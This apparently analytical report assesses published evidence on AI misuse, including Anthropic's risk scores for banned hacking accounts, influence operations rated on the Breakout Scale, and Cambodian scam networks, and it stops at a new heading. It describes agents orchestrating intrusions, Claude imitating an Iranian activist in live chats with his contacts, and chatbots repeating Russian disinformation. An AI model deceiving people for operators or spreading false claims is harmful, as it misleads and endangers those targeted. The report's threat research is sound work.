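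Guru and colleagues gave two examples that multiplication would hide. In one, an inexperienced user with no harmful intent experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Anthropic would still want to know that its model can produce such a thing. In the other, someone with obvious criminal intent builds working malware, but there is no sign yet of a victim. Anthropic would want to find such a case before anyone is harmed.

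Some invented scores show the drawback of adding the parts together. Suppose the malware developer gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 60. A second actor, who has already robbed several companies, gets 20 points for each part and also totals 60. Both deserve an investigator's time, but the totals would not show which one had hurt anyone. An account could even score 70 with no points for impact.

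#### What the score does not measure

ARiES scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 got the maximum of 100 with only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

The score does not measure uplift either, because it has no baseline. It may even be higher for actors who get less uplift, since skilled actors get more points and can usually do more without Claude. Yet Guru and colleagues sometimes treat a high score as a sign of uplift, for example when they discuss which actors "get the most uplift from AI".

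The Help Net Security headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* describes the attacks as successful, but the study can't support that claim because it did not measure how many attacks succeeded.

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between actors' technical sophistication and the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest (0.28 squared is about 0.08). But Claude graded the actors' skill from their prompts and use of tools. When an agent does most of the technical work, it is hard to tell from such records how much the person understands, and errors in the grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

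Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This fits the intuition that someone working inside another person's network is more worrying than someone still writing code. However, Guru and colleagues also list lateral movement among the activities with the highest "risk weight in our scoring". If that weight feeds into an account's total, part of the association is built into the score.

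### Whether the attackers became more dangerous

The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is unlikely to be due to chance. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two half-years, the difference of 22.6 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The margin would be somewhat wider if many accounts belonged to the same people.

Nearly all of the increase must have been from low to medium risk. Verizon reported that fewer than 1% of its 793 actors, at most seven people or groups, were in the high or critical tiers. So the figures don't show a large number of attackers becoming as dangerous as GTG-1002.

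They also can't show that more people are misusing AI for hacking, though Guru and colleagues list this among their key findings. Showing an increase would require a count of all such users, or at least of all bans, but the study covers only the accounts that Anthropic selected.

#### How much detection could explain

An account gets into the study only if Anthropic notices it, bans it and has enough detail about it. If higher-risk accounts became more likely to meet all three conditions while low-risk accounts did not, the share of higher-risk accounts in the study would rise even with no change in the attackers.

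Odds make it possible to work out how large this effect would have to be. Here the odds are the number of accounts at medium risk or above divided by the number at low risk:

- First half: 33.5 ÷ 66.5 = 0.504
- Second half: 56.1 ÷ 43.9 = 1.278

The odds in the study depend on the real population and on how likely each kind of account is to get in:

odds in the study = odds in the population × (chance that a higher-risk account gets in ÷ chance that a low-risk account gets in)

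If the odds in the population stayed the same, the ratio in brackets must have risen by a factor of 1.278 ÷ 0.504, or about 2.5.

For example, suppose 1,000 higher-risk and 1,000 low-risk accounts were active in each half-year. In the first, 101 higher-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones get into the study, so higher-risk accounts make up about 34% of it. In the second, Anthropic gets better at recognising serious misuse, and 256 higher-risk accounts get in, while the number of low-risk ones stays at 200. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, even though the population hasn't changed.

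A factor of 2.5 could result from smaller improvements that compound, such as higher-risk accounts becoming 36% more likely to pass each of the three stages. The improvements would have to favour higher-risk accounts, because if Anthropic had become twice as good at catching everyone, the shares would have stayed the same.

Some evidence suggests that detection did improve in this way. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, close to the middle of the study period, and The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that the company then added defences to flag such attacks. After hackers used Claude in a breach of Mexican government systems, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic said its latest model had better misuse detection. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase, but none of this evidence shows by how much.

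#### How better models could raise the score

The scores could also have risen because Claude improved. Part of the vulnerability score depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the second half of the study. The same person making the same request might therefore have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025.

A fairly small increase in scores could have moved many accounts into the medium tier. If scores followed a bell curve with an illustrative standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would take the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. If that rise came from a better model, it would reflect a change in the tool rather than in the people using it, though it would still matter to potential victims because the model may give an attacker more help.

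#### The evidence for a real change

Anthropic's main evidence that behaviour changed is a shift in what users asked for. Between the two half-years, use of Claude for account discovery (finding which user accounts exist on a victim's systems) rose 8.9%, and use for automated exfiltration rose 6.2%. Use for developing capabilities fell 12%, and use for phishing fell 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skills using Claude in live operations.

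These changes all fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are modest. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and found that the top techniques, and how often people used them, changed little. The median was 16 techniques in both halves, and the late stages of an attack remained a small part of the activity.

Better detection could also explain the shift in techniques. If Anthropic had become better at spotting people who were already inside a network, it would have banned more of them, and account discovery would have become more common in the data for that reason alone. The higher scores and the different techniques come from the same set of accounts, so both pieces of evidence would share the same bias.

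Google also reported more intrusions by agents during 2026, so at least some of the change in Anthropic's data is likely real. Google's report supports the direction of Anthropic's trend but not its size.

If both explanations are partly right, the real change was smaller than the headline figure. Suppose higher-risk and low-risk accounts were at first equally likely to be included in the study, and higher-risk accounts then became one and a half times as likely as low-risk ones to be included. The higher-risk share of the population would have risen from 33.5% to about 46%, instead of 56.1%, which would still be a worrying increase for six months.

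Anthropic could narrow the range of possible explanations by publishing the number of accounts in each half-year, how it found the accounts, and the average score for each part of ARiES. A rise mostly in the vulnerability score would suggest that better models were responsible. It would be harder to attribute the rise to better classifiers if it also appeared among accounts that outsiders had reported.

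Comparisons with future years will have the same difficulty. Anthropic has used the study's results to update its classifiers so that they catch more of the activity associated with high scores. Partly for that reason, a repeat of the study should find more high-risk accounts.

### How rare the techniques were

Defenders also need to know whether AI is leading attackers to unfamiliar methods. Verizon tested this using ATT&CK's list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, which shows the techniques each one uses. Its researchers reasoned that a technique found in very few of them must be rare in practice.

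The median observation involved a technique used by 55 programs on the list. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known program or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

This is good evidence that most people who misused Claude wanted help with common techniques, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. Verizon itself warned that "rare" meant uncommon within the existing catalogue, not novel. Its conclusion went a little further, stating that AI was "not yet unlocking these novel or rare attack surfaces". TechTarget similarly reported that attackers were using AI more for well-known techniques than for "novel or rare attacks", but the measure supports only the claims about rarity.

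An attack can be new even when ATT&CK already has a label for it. For example, ATT&CK has an entry for breaking in through a flaw in internet-facing software. That entry covers both attacks that use a flaw that has been public for ten years and attacks that use a flaw nobody else knows about. Only the second kind can succeed against a company that has installed every update, but Verizon would count both as equally ordinary.

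Verizon also compared Anthropic's data with its own records of breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques that actors used AI for when trying to get into a network. But attackers got in through phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggested that AI might not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it could be helping criminals defraud individuals, whom Verizon's records don't cover.

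That check is useful because it measures results instead of requests. But phishing's share could stay at 16% while the number of victims rose, if all kinds of attack grew at the same rate. The breaches also date from November 2024 to October 2025, so they don't cover the last few months of the misuse data.

### Why orchestration is missing from the data

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". Version 18 had entries for the separate steps of an attack but none for an agent orchestrating them.

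Suppose a team of five people spends a month breaking into a company, and an AI agent breaks into a similar company in an afternoon, with one person approving its work twice. If both attacks use the same ten techniques, their ATT&CK records will be identical. The differences in labour and speed, which are the main reasons to worry about the agent, do not appear in either record.

MITRE's records of GTG-1002 show this happening with a real attack. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* says in its written description that the operators used Claude Code agents to automate their work. The data file, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, records the same campaign as a list of standard techniques, such as account discovery. The file mentions Claude Code in a comment beside that entry, so anyone who counted only the technique numbers would miss that an AI agent had done the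 work.

The number of techniques GTG-1002 used didn't show this either. It used 30 across 13 tactics, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. Guru and colleagues called for new ATT&CK categories to cover how an agent links the stages of an attack.

All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study matched existing ATT&CK categories. This is weak evidence that attackers are doing nothing new, because the method could hardly have produced any other result. Anthropic extracted techniques in order to match them to the ATT&CK catalogue, with no way to record a technique that lacked an entry.

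The finding of little novelty therefore holds for individual steps but doesn't show how attackers combine them. It is somewhat reassuring for defenders, since their tools for spotting a stolen password or a suspicious program should still work when an agent is responsible. But defenders also have to act in time, and Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix software flaws that attackers were known to be using. An agent that can attack many companies in a day doesn't need a new technique if most of those companies are still weeks away from installing the fix.

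The catalogue has changed since Anthropic did its analysis. Version 19 split the tactic of avoiding detection, the largest in Anthropic's data, into two (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Version 20 added techniques that target or use AI (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists two new entries for prompt injection, giving an AI system instructions that make it act against its owner's wishes. Other entries cover asking public AI services for information and generating content.

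These additions will let analysts record more of what attackers do with AI, but an entry for a particular use of AI doesn't show whether a person or an agent ran the whole attack. To capture orchestration, analysts would also need to record how many steps an agent took between human decisions and how long those steps took. Anthropic published some timings of this kind for GTG-1002, but not for the 832 accounts.

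## Influence operations: how much was produced and how far it spread

Influence operations are harder to judge than hacks because their operators are trying to change what people think or do. Investigators can often confirm that a hacker succeeded by finding the stolen data. AI companies can count the posts and articles that influence operators asked a model to write. Most of the operations in published reports reached few people, and the reports don't show how many of those people changed their minds.

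### Output, exposure, engagement and persuasion

An operation's output is everything it produces, such as articles, comments and videos. Exposure is how many people see that material. Engagement is how many people respond in countable ways, such as sharing or replying to a post. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or do because of the operation.

An operation can produce a huge amount of content that almost nobody sees, or get plenty of engagement without persuading anyone. In one campaign that OpenAI reported, fake accounts complained about a legal case under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music. One reply was "eh????", which counts as engagement but is little evidence of persuasion.

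Operators can also fake exposure. Anthropic banned an account that an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, had used to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, and someone used it to request one million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account.

Persuasion matters most but is the hardest to measure because, like uplift, it has to be measured against a baseline. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. If opposition to a new data centre rises from 35% to 40% among people who saw a campaign against it, but also rises by five points among similar people who never saw it, the campaign probably changed nothing. Neither OpenAI nor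 Anthropic has reported such a comparison for any of the operations below.

### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed a way to compare influence operations while they are still running, when researchers can't realistically measure changes in opinion. Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, reasoned that an operation has to get its content in front of people before it can influence them. Researchers can usually see where an operation first posts something, and can then look for "breakouts", when people outside the operation carry its message to a new audience.

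| Category | How far the operation has spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no breakout | A Polish network that posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese spam network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on more than one | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
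| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

The categories describe potential impact. In May 2016, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. Nimmo put the operation in Category Six because of the risk of violence. But fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nobody outside the company knows whether it considered this a success.

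A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put "Trolling Stone", the campaign that annoyed Rolling Stone's readers, at the low end of Category Four because regional news outlets in Argentina had published some of its articles. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. OpenAI put the operation "Fish Food" in Category Three, although one of its tweets got more than 150,000 views and the main Telegram channel of the Russian network behind it had about 1.4 million subscribers.

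Companies may also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. By Nimmo's definition, that sounds more like Category Two. The ratings can separate a network whose accounts interact only with each other from one whose content aired on national radio, but a difference of one category may mean very little.

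### How far the published operations spread

OpenAI and Anthropic have used the scale for most of the influence operations they described in 2026.

| Operation | Output | Evidence of spread | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Tweets in batches of 50 | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement on most posts | One |
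| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Comments and images | No "meaningful breakout" | None given |
| LKM Company | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little visible response to most articles | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No breakout into real communities | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views, but some larger Telegram channels | Low Three |
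| "Fish Food" | Posts in several languages | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High Three |
| "Trolling Stone" | Articles and comments | Some articles in regional news outlets | Low Four |
| "No Bell" | Articles and posts about African politics | Articles on African news sites | Low Four |
| Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

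#### Two Chinese campaigns about American technology

The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and posted that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills, often linking to real news stories. OpenAI, which has an interest in this debate, acknowledged that the campaign exploited concerns people already had. Any persuasion would therefore be very hard to detect, because Americans who read the same news stories might have reached the same view without seeing the fake accounts.

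"Tech and Tariffs" criticised American trade and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They were probably connected to a network that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no sign that the claim had spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large following had repeated it.

#### Thousands of articles and a fake think tank

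LKM Company, the French advertising agency, used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant. Sometimes it rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic thinks customers were paying for the coverage, partly because 318 of the articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and usually supported its government's position, but it could not identify the customers.

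If so, LKM could make money without persuading anyone, as long as its customers were satisfied with a long list of articles. Other operations also seem to have measured their work by volume. The instructions for "Trolling Stone" required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and OpenAI judged that the campaign was designed to look popular rather than become so. Volume targets may be why some operators keep publishing with hardly any readers. AI makes these targets easier to meet, so output could grow a lot without any increase in influence.

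The International Burke Institute (IBI) put more effort into seeming credible. It used copied articles to look like a research centre, listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI found that the IBI's social media posts typically got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though follower counts don't measure how many people read each post.

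#### A radio station in the Central African Republic

Unlike the others, the operation Anthropic calls GTG-04001 had a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The material praised the government and Wagner, and attacked France and the opposition. The operator also got airtime on the national broadcaster by offering its journalists places on a Russian state media training programme.

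Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, but its breakout was unusual because the operators did not have to persuade an independent editor to carry their work. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner found that Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017, long before it used Claude, so AI didn't give the operation its audience. It did save the operator a lot of work. Claude wrote scripts and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used it to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire.

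Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic did not report how many people listened to the station or believed what they heard.

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 case is unusual because it includes an operator's own account of the work's scale and results. The operator, linked to Chinese law enforcement, used ChatGPT mainly to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations", the reports' term for covert campaigns against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

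#### The plan ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised China's treatment of people in Inner Mongolia. The proposed campaign had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, including through complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents
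- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- directing anger at American tariffs
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five parts and left out Inner Mongolia. It mentioned a distinctive hashtag that means "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI found on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, beside cartoons attacking Takaichi. This is good evidence that the campaign happened. The material didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the refusal can't have delayed the campaign by more than a couple of weeks.

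The campaign reached few people. The videos OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views each, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. Most of the tweets got no response. OpenAI probably saw only part of it, because the user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

#### Staff, accounts and local models

The reports described a much larger organisation behind this campaign. According to one, 300 operators in the user's province were working on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. Together the operators used thousands of accounts and claimed to have posted on more than 300 foreign platforms. They had a list of over 100 tactics.

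The teams also used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and create content, apparently mostly with open-weight models on their own computers. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this or the staff numbers. If the reports are accurate, a ban by any one AI company would remove only a small part of the organisation's tools.

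One update recorded more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Someone reporting to superiors has a reason to exaggerate success, so this poor result is more believable than a good one would have been. The number of posts that got this much engagement from outsiders could be even lower if some of the shares came from the operation's own accounts.

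#### Harassment

Some of the work didn't need an audience. Operators spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. The user claimed that others had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States about making public statements. The user also described filing thousands of complaints to get X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo. X had restricted the account by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause.

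The reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less, or stopped entirely, because of the harassment. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and Hui and two other targets it checked were still active. But an operation that frightens one person into silence has done serious harm even if nobody else sees its posts. OpenAI did not give the case a Breakout rating, and a rating would have been little help in judging this kind of harm.

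### Whether distribution is the bottleneck

The usual explanation for these weak results, which Nimmo gave in 2024, is that AI doesn't solve propagandists' main problem, distribution. A new account on X starts with no followers, however good its posts are.

A simple formula shows why this matters:

people persuaded = people reached × share of them who change their minds

An article that persuades 10% of 50 readers changes five minds, while one that persuades only 0.1% of a million readers changes 1,000. Using a model to double the first article's persuasiveness would be a significant achievement, but it would persuade only five more people.

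An operator of "Fish Food" generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI.

That conclusion is reasonable, though the sample is small. The tweets differed, and the operators might have given the best ones to their biggest accounts, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one. All six tweets were AI-generated, so they can't show whether human writers would have done better or worse.

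Cases involving Russian state media support the same explanation. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users wrote material for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. At least some of it aired, because the users already worked with established newsrooms. Anthropic found that material in its nine influence cases reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

#### Getting past editors

Better writing might, however, help an operation spread its content. "No Bell", which probably originated in Russia, had little success on social media but got African news websites to publish its articles. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists.

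AI may have helped the operators get articles published, since outlets are presumably more likely to accept a fluent article than a clumsy one. But editors do not seem to have been very demanding. A website in Ghana published one article that was garbled because somebody had removed its dashes to hide the use of AI. The operators' choice of outlets with weak checks may have mattered more than the quality of the writing.

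#### Buying an audience

*Generative propaganda* challenges the idea that distribution is such an obstacle. For the paper, researchers interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. They included fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both countries, and in India also influencers and political consultants who made campaign material. The researchers found that political campaigns could buy distribution on a large grey market by hiring influencers or paying content farms, which build audiences to sell access to them. Campaigns could also message voters directly on encrypted apps.

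This is a good objection to the claim that distribution stops every operator, but it doesn't show that AI has solved the problem, because campaigns hired influencers before they had language models. Distribution seems to be a serious obstacle for operators without money or connections and a much smaller one for a government or a rich political party. One "Fish Food" user worked on proposals for campaigns in Africa, with ideas that included local agents and large events. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that these plans had gone ahead, but they suggest that the operators did not expect generated text alone to be enough.

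AI may gradually make it easier for influence operations to reach people by helping content farms build audiences to sell. People in Taiwan told the researchers that content farms were expanding from text into video, which is popular and harder for fact-checkers to monitor.

### Whether early bans kept the audiences small

An operation that loses its accounts in its first weeks has had little chance to find an audience. This applies most strongly to the Malaysian platform. Its operators registered their fake news site on 10 May 2026, and its YouTube channel had published only one video. Anthropic banned the account by August, so nobody knows whether the operation would have grown.

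Other operations had much more time to spread. IBI's website dates from February 2025, about 18 months before OpenAI published its report, and LKM's sites had been publishing for months before Anthropic acted. "Stop News" also remained small after it returned from its first ban.

Early bans are an even weaker explanation for the Chinese case. Posts from the Takaichi campaign got almost no response, but OpenAI's ban can't be the reason, since the campaign apparently didn't use ChatGPT for them. OpenAI linked the user's work to Spamouflage, and Nimmo had found five years earlier, in 2020, that all the reactions to Spamouflage's posts came from its own accounts.

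But social media companies were removing accounts throughout this period. They took down almost 200 in the first days of the Takaichi campaign, and X suspended accounts connected with "Tech and Tariffs" independently of OpenAI. Accounts that keep being removed can't build a following, so the small audiences are partly evidence that platforms' defences work. Similar operations might do better on a platform that stopped enforcing its rules.

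### What engagement misses

Most people who read a post don't like, share or comment on it. Some may still change their minds, so low engagement is weak evidence that nobody was persuaded. Low exposure is much stronger evidence, since a video with four views can't have persuaded more than a handful of people. Most published cases report engagement in more detail than exposure, so operations such as LKM's may have persuaded some people.

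Propaganda can also work without convincing anyone that a particular claim is true. People in Taiwan worried about distortion, in which a flood of posts makes one view seem more popular or draws attention away from another. The posts can have this effect even if nobody replies to them. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared distortion to an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic.

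Language models can phrase the same message in hundreds of ways. In *Generative propaganda*, an Indian influencer says that fact-checkers notice spam when the captions all look alike, and that ChatGPT provided more variety. The paper also reports an experiment by other researchers on this technique, which they call AIPasta. People were significantly more likely to think posts reflected a real consensus when AI had varied the wording than when the posts were copied and pasted.

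This is evidence of a real advantage over older methods, but the effect was on people's impression of how popular an opinion was, which doesn't necessarily change their own opinion or their vote. The posts also have to appear where people will see them. Most of the Takaichi posts had so few views that varied wording would hardly have helped, though comments under a popular magazine's posts could reach the magazine's audience.

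The researchers heard of relatively few deepfakes, realistic fake depictions of candidates, in the two elections, although people had expected them to be the main problem. Indian creators often made it obvious that they had used AI, for example by turning a politician into a cartoon, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. One consultant said the audience got the message even though it knew the picture was not real. Fear of prosecution is much less likely to restrain an anonymous operator in another country.

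The study shows what people made and why, but not how it affected voters, because its researchers did not interview audiences. Its evidence also comes from 2024 tools. DiResta (2026) takes a similar view of more recent campaigns in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, arguing that AI can increase their quantity and quality but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

### Operations that need only a few people

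The Breakout Scale works best for operations meant to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works less well for operations that don't need wide exposure, such as those aimed at building relationships or joining a community. Anthropic made the same point in April 2025 about a service that ran fake social media personas for clients.

One of Anthropic's 2026 cases shows how much a rating can leave out. People working for media outlets of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, used Claude to imitate a real activist. Claude learned his writing style from about 8,400 of his posts, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The group also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran and sent a made-up news story to more than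 30 contacts at once.

Anthropic put this operation in Category Two, along with LKM's unread websites. But 30 people who trust the sender may be easier to influence than thousands of strangers. Those living in Iran could also face serious consequences for political activity. Anthropic did not report what any of the 30 did in response.

The operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had an even smaller target audience. Its operator wrote testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, it says it could not confirm that any of the testimony had reached its intended audience. The operation is in Category Three because of its social media activity. If the testimony had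 changed a government's policy, the operation would belong in Category Six, however few people had heard the testimony.

#### Answers from chatbots

Propaganda can now also reach people through AI systems that answer questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published in November 2026, describes a fake video linked to Russia that accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The video appeared the day after early voting began. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims.

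When a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate, there are no public likes or shares for investigators to count, and the voter may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. Operators therefore have a reason to publish articles that chatbots might draw on, even if few people read them directly. LKM, for instance, designed its articles to rank well in search engines, though Anthropic did not report that any chatbot had used them. One documented case doesn't show how common the problem is, but it gives reason to doubt that a site with no visible audience is harmless.

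#### Interactive bots

Researchers were already worried about the use of language models in influence operations before ChatGPT became widely used. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that these models would make operations easier to scale and harder to discover, and suggested that they could allow new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with people one-on-one.

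The prediction about scale has held up well, but there is less evidence of successful chatbots. According to Mitchell, Google found in its September 2026 report that AI had made influence operators more productive at translation, writing and creating personas, but had not greatly expanded what they could do. Google had not seen anyone successfully deploy an interactive AI bot system in a live influence campaign.

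Anthropic described the imitation of the Iranian activist that same month. The two findings are compatible, because Google may not have seen that operation and might not have called it successful if it had. But the case shows that operators have moved beyond experiments with interactive systems. Google's finding is therefore better evidence that such systems were still rare in autumn 2026 than that they don't work.

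## Fraud: what AI changes in the business of scams

AI could help scammers more than it has helped most influence operations. Much of a scammer's work is talking to strangers, often in a foreign language, which language models do well. Scammers also don't need a large audience, because one victim's savings can pay for thousands of unanswered messages. And they can tell whether a scam worked by whether the money arrived, while a propagandist may never find out whether anyone changed their mind. The published cases show scammers using models heavily, but contain very little information about how much more money they made as a result.

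### From first contact to payment

OpenAI divides a scam into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact with a stranger. In the zing, the scammer stirs up an emotion such as attraction, greed or fear, so that the target trusts the scammer or acts in a hurry. The sting is the demand for money.

OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a task scam, in which scammers offer people easy online work and then ask them to pay before they can collect their earnings. This group, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write a text message and sent it to apparently random British mobile numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator. The scammers offered more than $5 for liking one TikTok post, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. People who replied were sent to a "mentor" on Telegram, who talked about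 earnings and bonuses and then asked for a deposit. One message asked for £20 in cryptocurrency.

This group used ChatGPT mostly for translation. The scammers spoke Chinese, and their targets wrote in languages that included English, Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. But the routine greetings sent on WhatsApp and Telegram did not seem to come from ChatGPT. Scammers can write one greeting and send it to everyone, so a model is more useful later, when each target says something different. OpenAI saw targets demanding refunds, so some people did pay, but it could not tell how many.

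Scammers can also use models to create the fake people in a scam. In one investment scam that OpenAI reported in October 2025, the scammers made up a conversation in which half a dozen members of a WhatsApp group discussed their trades, and translated it all from Chinese in one go. Anyone who joined the group soon saw this conversation. Other scammers used ChatGPT to write life stories for fake investment experts and then to reply to targets as those experts.

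### The Cambodian scam centres

"Date Bait", which OpenAI reported in February 2026, automated more of the conversation. Its operators advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, scammers used ChatGPT and automated replies to press the men to pay for a series of "missions". They called the last and largest payment "the kill". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. That is about $1,200, although OpenAI converts it to $12,000.

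The romance scam that may have been taking thousands of dollars a day still needed a lot of people. It had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work, and it used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time.

"False Witness", a scam described in the same report, targeted people who had already lost money to an earlier one. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six fake firms, promised to recover the money and asked for fees in advance, such as 15% of the sum supposedly recovered. They again used ChatGPT most often for translation, but also to produce paperwork, including a fake membership card for the New York State Bar and confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking help elsewhere. Individual victims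 may have lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

The scammers impersonated the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects reports of online fraud. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. The $1.4 billion may include money lost in the original scams, and the FBI doesn't say how much of it went to this group.

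OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another network, probably based in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet. It ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police, sometimes combining several of these in one approach. OpenAI found it through a tip from WhatsApp. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and its users mentioned victims who lost thousands of dollars, but the total is unknown.

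Some of its users kept records of workers' debts, wage deductions and fines, and others discussed what seemed to be detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any individual, but criminal groups in the region are known to trap people in scam centres and force them to work.

The same users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, so the network apparently still wanted people to do the talking even though it had ChatGPT. This is possibly because workers who can't leave cost very little, which makes replacing them with software less attractive. Such a group may benefit more from the languages a model can write in than from the wages it saves.

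### North Korean remote workers

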